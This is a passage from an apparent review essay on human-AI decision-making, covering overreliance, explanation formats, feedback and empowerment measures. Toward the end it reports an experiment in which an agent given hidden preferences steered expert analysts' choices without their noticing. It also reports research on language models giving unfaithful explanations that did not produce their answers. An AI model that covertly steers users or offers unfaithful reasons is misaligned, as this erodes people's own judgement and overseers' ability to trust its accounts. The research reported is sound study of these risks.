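This brings her estimate to about 40 per cent. She has given the AI only about a quarter of the weight she should give independent evidence, but her estimate has still moved too far.

*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) reports that fact-checkers who could see an AI's score did worse than the AI alone when it was very confident about whether a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95 per cent. Alex Moehring, who worked on both the fact-checking and radiology projects, told Krass that this was mostly because the fact-checkers were overconfident in their own information. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own evidence fairly well and had more trouble with the AI's.

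So people can fail to defer properly for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make the double counting worse. Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or focusing an AI's training on what its users tend to miss, so that its evidence overlaps less with theirs. The second would make the AI less accurate alone but possibly more useful to a radiologist.

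Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis of their radiology data, by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist benefited from using it. This casts doubt on the idea that more capable people know better when to trust an AI, but it doesn't settle the question, because the best radiologists also had the least room to improve. Still, it suggests that an employer can't simply choose its most experienced staff and expect them to use AI well.

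The classifiers in both experiments gave only a number. The radiologists couldn't find out what in the image had led to that number, or point out something the AI might have missed. The classifier was close to an oracle by Wang's standard, so a tool that people could question might produce a different result.

### Where people still add something

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found that conversing with a chatbot clearly improved people's accuracy. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16, even though Llama alone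 scored lower than they did. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

People using the chatbot improved even on questions it couldn't answer by itself, so they can't have been just copying its answers. For example, a person might notice that the chatbot has misread the question, or use one correct step from an otherwise faulty solution.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a fixed AI recommendation with an explanation and couldn't reply to it. People gained only when the AI was right. On every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working without it. They achieved between 21 and 38 per cent of the improvement that was possible if they had always known when to follow the AI and when to follow their own judgement.

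This is fairly good evidence for Wang's view that systems people can work with are better than ones that only deliver an answer. But the two experiments used different people, tasks and AI systems, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Both chatbots are also old, and some of the gain may have come from users making the chatbot try again or check its work, which current models often do without prompting.

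Riedl and Weidmann also found that working well with AI is partly a separate ability. At least 38 per cent of the variation in this ability couldn't be predicted from how well people did alone. People who did better with AI tended to write messages that took account of what information the chatbot had or needed, and this habit didn't predict their scores alone. In the formula, a person's f and c depend on how well she understands the AI as well as the subject.

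People may contribute differently when the work has no single right answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products and packaging, alone or in pairs and with or without GPT-4. Expert judges scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

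Once AI was available, a second person therefore added almost nothing to the average, but may have mattered more for the best proposals. Pairs with AI were 9.2 percentage points more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, while individuals with AI were not significantly more likely to do so.

Participants had to write five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while pairs with AI did so roughly 37 per cent of the time. The pairs with AI had good enough ideas that their final proposals were still better. But the result suggests dividing the work differently, with AI helping to generate ideas and people choosing between them without its help, though the experiment didn't test this.

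The study also had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so there is no way to tell how much the professionals improved on what it would have written anyway. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, nearly word for word. Presumably some had guided it through several drafts and others had copied the first.

### Costly mistakes and the EU's oversight rule

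Accuracy counts every mistake equally, though in practice some are often worse than others. The tenant who repaired 30 labels and spoiled 45 made the lease program less accurate. But if she missed an unusual clause she might lose her deposit, whereas mistaking a standard clause for an unusual one might lead only to a phone call. Her involvement is worthwhile if the mistakes she repairs would have been, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. With a program that is 99 per cent accurate, and the same f and c, they would have to be more than 16.5 times as harmful.

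Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions. They write that even if an AI is more accurate and cheaper, it may be right to involve people who can reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. This is a sound reason for having a person in the loop, but only if the person catches those particular errors. Neither an average accuracy score nor the person's general competence can show whether they do.

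The European Union's AI Act relies on a person in the loop for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

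Agarwal's radiologists would probably have met much of that description. They were qualified professionals, and before starting they studied the AI's performance, looked at 50 example cases and had to pass a comprehension test. They still gained nothing on average from seeing its estimates. An employer could therefore meet the Act's requirements on competence and training and still have an overseer who makes decisions worse.

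Employers have some time to find out whether theirs do. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The oversight duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

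## Do explanations help users judge an answer?

Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for each condition but no reasons for it. Given his objection to oracles, Wang would expect reasons to help.

However, explanations can affect users in different ways. Suppose the lease program marks the repairs clause as unusual. A fluent paragraph about tenants' rights might persuade the tenant to accept the label whether or not it is right. If the program showed the usual wording beside the clause, she could check the label herself. A note that the program flags nearly every clause that mentions a roof would help her judge how seriously to take its other flags. An explanation of what landlords normally have to repair would teach her something she could use without the program. Most experiments measure only whether people decide better with an explanation than without one, so researchers have to infer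 which of these effects occurred.

### Explanations that persuade

In early experiments, people who received an AI's recommendation with an explanation did better than people working alone. But the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone scored 51 per cent, the AI alone 87 and the two together 75. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even an explanation they barely read.

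Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions like those used in American law school admissions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, a program highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments because they found no program that could produce reasonable ones.

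On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw highlighted passages explaining the recommendation, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations brought no significant further gain on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher chose the passages to highlight.

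The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes on that task were on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned early on not to trust it too much.

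Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued only for the AI's top answer when it was confident, and for the two most likely answers when it wasn't. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was uncertain, as intended. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer after doubting the AI's recommendation.

### Explanations that people can check

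To explain the disappointing results, two members of that team later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Highlighted words in a film review rarely do this. They may show that the program detected praise for the special effects, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review. By contrast, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify an answer about where Einstein was born.

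Checkable answers can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names the object in a photograph and is right only 10 per cent of the time, and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time. If its explanations let her tell perfectly when it is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself:

accuracy = 0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.82

The user never overturns a right answer and corrects 80 per cent of the wrong ones. This is close to what Wang assumed about hybrids, but her performance depends on how easily she can check the answers.

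Fok and Weld compared their idea with the results of earlier experiments on 29 tasks. On 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. On five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both. On the other three, the pair also did better, but it had done so without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known.

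In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort more directly. They suspected that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

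On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often whether or not they saw the path, though the researchers had expected it to help on medium ones. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, the path reduced overreliance. Following a line through a maze that size takes far less work than searching for the exit.

The form of the explanation mattered too. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI listed the path as directions ("left, up, right") than when it drew the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the drawn path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to fifty also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, which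 designers can influence, rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

Their mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path. The lease program could accurately quote the two months' notice in clause 4 and still mislead the tenant, because clause 19 sets a minimum term of a year. Some answers also can't be confirmed by a single path or quotation. A path through a wall proves that this route fails, but not that the maze has no exit. Similarly, one quotation can support "the landlord must repair the boiler", but no quotation can establish that the lease never mentions pets. To check that, the tenant would have to search the whole document.

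Some answers can't be checked when they are given. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether a defendant will offend again, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation may still reveal a gross error, as when a program that looks for lung cancer bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But a program can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.

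### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people put in more effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

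Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used forcing designs, which made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those using the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, which means that the forcing designs left much of the harm in place.

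Over all the meals, forcing made little difference. People identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, their success rate fell slightly, from roughly 72 per cent to 67. Making people more sceptical seems to have led them to reject some good advice as well as bad.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex and were slightly less interested in using them than the designs that gave immediate advice (3.62 versus 3.78 out of 5), though this second difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing on the full task of choosing both ingredients, so a design that relies on extra thinking may be least useful to the people who are least inclined to check the AI's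 advice.

### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts when a system recommends an answer. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, without choosing for you. When Miller asked an audience of more than a hundred people which they would prefer, three chose Bluster. Yet most AI systems that offer explanations work like Bluster, and a user who disagrees gets little help in assessing her own alternative.

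Miller proposes systems that work like Prudence. They don't start with a recommendation, so the user has less reason to fix on one answer, and she decides which possibilities to examine. This process takes time, so he recommends it for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and are accountable for. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that even people making those decisions may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

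In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the proposal on house prices. Participants had to decide whether each of twelve houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. For each price band, the program calculated how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against it:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature, if the price is high) ÷ P(feature, if the price is not high)]

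Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The ratio is 3, and the feature's weight is the logarithm of that ratio. The weight is positive, so good construction counts in favour of a high price. A feature equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. The program can add up the weights if it treats the features as independent.

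The 302 participants saw either a recommendation with its evidence or the evidence for all three bands with no recommendation, and spent about 18 minutes on the task either way. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no recommendation chose the same answer as the AI 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for people who saw one. When the AI was right, they chose a different answer 24.4 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent. Their judgements were slightly better overall, on a score that also rewards people for being confident only when they are right.

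The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong half the time, which makes resisting its advice unusually valuable. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, avoiding its mistakes would raise their accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, while rejecting its right answers would lower it by about 6. The method would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, or sooner, because people who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. People might trust a better AI more, which would change this calculation.

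Evidence can also mislead people when the system makes no recommendation. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, but the real price was high, and everyone who saw the evidence chose medium. Showing evidence without a recommendation did help when two price bands had similar support, because people could see that the answer was uncertain.

### Tests with language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and the explanations are often well written. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers presented as coming from a new model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some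 with neither.

Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers from 67 to 78 per cent, and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 per cent. Sources raised agreement with right answers to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68 per cent. Half the answers were wrong, so averaging people's accuracy on right and wrong answers gives their overall accuracy, which was 44.5 per cent with the answer alone, 47.7 with an explanation, 52.6 with sources and 51.5 with both. Sources helped even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

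This fits Fok and Weld's view fairly well, since a source gives the reader something to check. But the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often conflicted with the pages it cited. A model that cites poor sources, or cites good ones for claims they don't support, would protect readers less from wrong answers. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

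Explanations also made people less curious. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 per cent when it included one. People who feel satisfied with an answer may never use an interactive tool's options for questioning it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied problems that people could follow but probably not solve. They asked high school graduates to judge answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it replies. Each of 125 people judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The rates that Palod and colleagues report imply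 the following results:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the arguments for and against made people noticeably less willing to accept wrong answers while also helping them recognise right ones. Palod and colleagues consider this the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and they describe the traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but uninformative. Calling the traces uninformative seems too harsh, because they raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw the trace judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides.

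These differences are small. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 53 to 47 per cent represents about six judgements. The results do suggest that arguments for and against can help people using a language model, as Miller hoped. But he also proposed removing the recommendation, and these participants always saw the model's answer. The best format may also depend on the user. Traces and summaries seemed to help most when people knew the kind of problem, while two-sided arguments seemed to help most when people doubted they could solve it.

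### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A language model's stated reasons may have played no part in producing its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how a system reached its output. Explanations from older systems could be unfaithful too, since the highlights on the reviews in Bansal's study came from a method that only approximates what a classifier does. But a paragraph in ordinary language looks much more like a person's account of her own thinking than highlights do.

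ChatGPT can easily give reasons for an answer that those reasons didn't produce. When preparing their study materials, Kim and colleagues told it which answer was correct, whether or not it was, and asked it to explain why. The researchers had chosen the answers beforehand, so the reasons can't have produced them. Yet the explanations resembled those ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question, and only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

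Palod's study gives even clearer evidence that a sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. People found R1's own traces, and summaries of them, the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found arguments about R1's answers more helpful, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and others in which people who saw only one explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

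A reasoning trace is more likely to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, because the model writes the trace first. But Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces that didn't need to make sense to a reader. The meaning a reader finds in a trace may therefore not be what leads the model to its answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also generally show users what appears to be a summary instead of the trace, and the summary could also differ from the model's computation.

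*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work that scored how strongly models' explanations supported or contradicted their outputs and found that many explanations failed to support them. This differs from unfaithfulness, because an explanation can support an answer without having played any part in producing it. These studies show that both failures occur, but they don't measure how often the newest models give unfaithful reasons in everyday use.

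Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer. If the lease program cites clause 19 for a one-year minimum term, and the tenant can confirm this by reading the clause, she doesn't need to know how the model found it. Faithfulness matters when she has to rely on the process. If the program's explanation for calling the rent fair is that it compared forty similar flats, she needs to know whether it actually did so, and a record of its searches would be better evidence than the explanation. An employer auditing hiring software also needs faithful explanations, in case the software attributes a rejection to lack of experience when the applicant's address was the real reason.

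### Learning when to distrust the system

A user who can't check an answer may still learn which answers to distrust if she gets outcome feedback, meaning that someone tells her the right answer after each case. Over many cases, she might notice that the lease program is usually right when it cites a statute and often wrong when it appeals to "common practice". Even an unfaithful explanation could help her in this way, provided its style correlates with the program's mistakes.

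*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the 74 studies from Vaccaro's original meta-analysis. Only ten of them had given participants outcome feedback. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without being told the right answers.

Their measure is again Hedges' g, which is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average score of people working with the AI and that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Suppose the AI alone averages 80 points, more than people alone, and the standard deviation is 10. A g of −0.31 means that people with the AI average about 77, and a g of 0.3 means that they average 83.

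Among studies that gave explanations without feedback, g was −0.31 (148 effect sizes, 95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Among those that gave both, it was 0.3, but with only 24 effect sizes and an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. This gain is tentative because the interval includes no synergy and even a modest loss. There was stronger evidence of a difference between the two groups, which Berger and colleagues estimated at 0.60, with a 97 per cent probability that feedback was associated with better results. They found no clear sign that feedback mattered when there were no explanations.

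These results are correlational because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Studies that provide feedback may differ in other ways that help people do well. In Bansal's experiment, one of the ten, participants learned the right answer after every case. But they also worked with an AI no better than themselves and earned bonuses for beating it, and either could have contributed to the synergy.

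The same experiment shows why a positive g doesn't mean that the explanations helped. People who saw explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone, which counts as synergy. But people who saw only the recommendation and the confidence figure did just as well. Berger's g compares the combination with the better of the person or the AI working alone, so it doesn't measure how well people would have done with the AI's help but without explanations.

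Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for the study features that Vaccaro had examined, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all twelve versions. This makes it less likely that one of those features accounts for the results, but features nobody recorded still could. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. Researchers have largely neglected the question. Only six of the 124 studies of people making decisions with AI in another survey, cited by Berger and colleagues, had offered outcome feedback.

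The averages may also understate what people can learn, because they include early cases, when people had little chance to improve. In three datasets that recorded the order of the cases, people gradually learned to follow an AI that performed better than they did, but only when they had useful signals to learn from.

Outside a laboratory, those signals are often slow or missing. The tenant may not discover that the program misread her deposit clause until she moves out, and if her landlord returns the money anyway, she may never find out. A letting agency that handles three hundred renewals a month would learn faster if somebody recorded which clauses later caused disputes. Practice cases with known answers could help sooner, though 50 examples weren't enough for the radiologists in Agarwal's study.

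## Whose judgement ends up in the result?

A letting agency can eventually learn whether the lease program labelled a clause correctly, but it can't learn in the same way whether a tenant was right to contest the ban on pets and accept the rent increase, because another sensible tenant might do the opposite. In decisions like this, a person's contribution lies in how far the result depends on her, which an accuracy score can't show.

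### Three meanings of agency

Wang tells designers to value human agency, but "agency" can mean several things. If no letter goes to the landlord until the tenant approves it, she has a formal right to decide. She may also feel in control, because she pressed buttons and the draft changed. She has actual influence if the letter would have been different had she wanted something different.

The right to decide, influence over the result and a sense of control can each exist without the others. An official who signs two hundred forms a day has the right to decide but little influence. Composers in Louie's study felt much more in control when they could steer the AI, but their music was only modestly better.

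People are also bad at recognising what has influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

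### Measuring what a person could change

Some researchers who build AI assistants use a formal measure of influence called empowerment. It is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens afterwards:

empowerment = largest possible value of [uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the action is known]

"Largest possible" means the highest figure that any way of choosing actions can give. The figure is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

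Suppose the jargon slider has four positions, and each reliably produces a different version of the lease. If the tenant picks a position at random, an onlooker has to guess among four equally likely versions, which is two bits of uncertainty. Learning the position removes that uncertainty, so the tenant's empowerment is two bits. If two positions produce the same text, her empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. If the slider has no effect and the model writes a new version at random each time, her empowerment is zero, even though she would still see the text change whenever she moved the slider and might well feel in control.

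Unreliable controls fall in between. Suppose she has two buttons, "plainer" and "closer to the original", and 10 per cent of the time the program does the opposite of what she asked. Her empowerment is then about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 if the buttons always worked.

The measure counts differences whether or not she cares about them, so four versions that differ only in font would also score two bits. It captures only what she could change, even if she never changes anything.

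Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase human empowerment, which means keeping as many outcomes as possible within a person's reach. Other assistants usually have to infer what the person wants, which is hard when she might have many different goals. Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for an assistant that learns in real time, so they used a faster approximation. They report success with people doing a difficult remote-control task in simulation.

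*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes *Empower*, a method that trains a language-model assistant to write only predictable text. From text that people have already written, the method selects the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.3, the first three have a combined probability of 0.94, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.28. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and stop. The person chooses the fourth word, where the text could go several ways. In programming, this should mean that the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the person.

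*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that increasing a person's empowerment can conflict with her goal when pursuing that goal closes off other goals. Signing a lease, for example, rules out every other flat for a year, so an assistant designed only to preserve her options would advise against it.

Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a simulated grid in which a box traps a bystander in a corner. The assistant learned to leave the box where it was, because the user never needed to go there. In this case, an assistant that inferred the user's goal left the bystander even worse off than one that maximised the user's empowerment.

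### A little control goes a long way

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce it. In three studies, they paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm that experts had built.

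People chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not to mind much how little they had.

When a task has a right answer, letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's estimates can make them more accurate. Suppose an algorithm's estimates of fair rent are wrong by £60 on average, and a tenant can use a slider to move each one by up to £10. Her average error can't exceed £70, however badly she adjusts them. If she would otherwise have rejected the algorithm and relied on guesses that were wrong by £120 on average, the slider has reduced her average error by at least £50.

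But it also means that a designer can win people's acceptance while giving them almost no influence. A jargon slider that runs only from "plain" to "slightly plainer" might please tenants nearly as much as one that runs back to the original text, but it would be much less useful to a tenant preparing for court. How many people use a slider, and how much they like it, are therefore weak evidence that it lets them shape the result.

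### An experiment with coin flips

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much influence experts keep when they have full authority to decide. Fifty professional analysts practised in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. They had to estimate whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then advise the cooperative's board whether to extend the service to all its farms or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

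To reach an estimate, each analyst had to make four decisions. Each had two defensible options, which Turner (2026) sets out in *AI advice and expert judgment*:

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time | Levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Those using the service | The whole membership |
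| How to weight them | All farms equally | By production |

Any of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to take it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that preference as its own and make the best honest case for it. The agent was told not to lie or falsify data, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

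The analysts' choices matched the agent's preferences 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the agent had no influence. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, reports figures for each decision, from 81 per cent for which farms to cover to 92 per cent for what to measure.

An agreement rate of 86 per cent means that analysts chose an option about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and 14 per cent when it favoured the other. The difference of 72 percentage points is the paper's main estimate of the agent's influence. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin toss determined about 72 per cent of the decisions, and the other 28 per cent would have been the same either way. The analysts had plenty of empowerment, since they could have chosen any of 16 combinations,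 but they mostly didn't use it.

Analysts often gave up a view they already held when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two choices in the plan, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

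The agent also had a preference about the final recommendation, but its direct effect there was smaller. Analysts recommended extending the service 54 per cent of the time when the agent favoured extending it and 36 per cent when it favoured ending it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the earlier choices had already shaped much of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four decisions alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

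Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had gone against it at least once (73).

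### How far the result can be trusted

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, lists several limitations that Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. They used one task with synthetic data and told the agent to take sides. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

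IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the effect did not reliably vary with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. The study had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, there is reason to doubt that expertise would help much here. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. That scrutiny finds errors, but it may help less with the options in Anthropic's study, which weren't errors.

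Models have preferences even without an instruction to take sides, so the instruction matters less than it may seem. When the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. This is a problem for *Empower*, which lets the assistant write whatever is predictable. A choice can be predictable because a model nearly always makes it the same way, even if competent people would disagree about it.

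Eleven other analysts from the same recruitment pool chose to work without the agent. According to 新智元, six of them made serious mistakes in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. The gap in serious mistakes is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to work alone, so the analysts who turned down the agent may have differed from those who accepted it in skill or in how they approach a test.

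If the comparison is even roughly right, taking the agent away would be a poor solution, because the cooperative would get more incorrect analyses, even though more would reflect their authors' own choices.

### Deference or persuasion?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts simply deferred to the agent or whether it gave them good reasons. Their results fit either answer.

The headline figure makes the persuasion look worse than it was. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so following it did not mean accepting a wrong answer. Someone new to farming may have no opinion about whether to measure yield by area or by cost, and a sound argument for either is a good enough reason to choose it. People also tend to repeat arguments that persuaded them, as most of the analysts later did.

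However, the analysts often did little to test the agent's argument, and in 39 per cent of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Analysts who repeated its arguments afterwards may not have been convinced by them, since someone who agreed without much thought and then had to give a reason would probably give the one she had just read.

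Even if the agent's reasons did persuade the analysts, they heard the case for only one option. If they had heard the best argument for each, the coin flip should have made little difference. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having the agent give some analysts good reasons, some weak ones and some none. If agreement stayed near 86 per cent in all three groups, the reasons had little effect.

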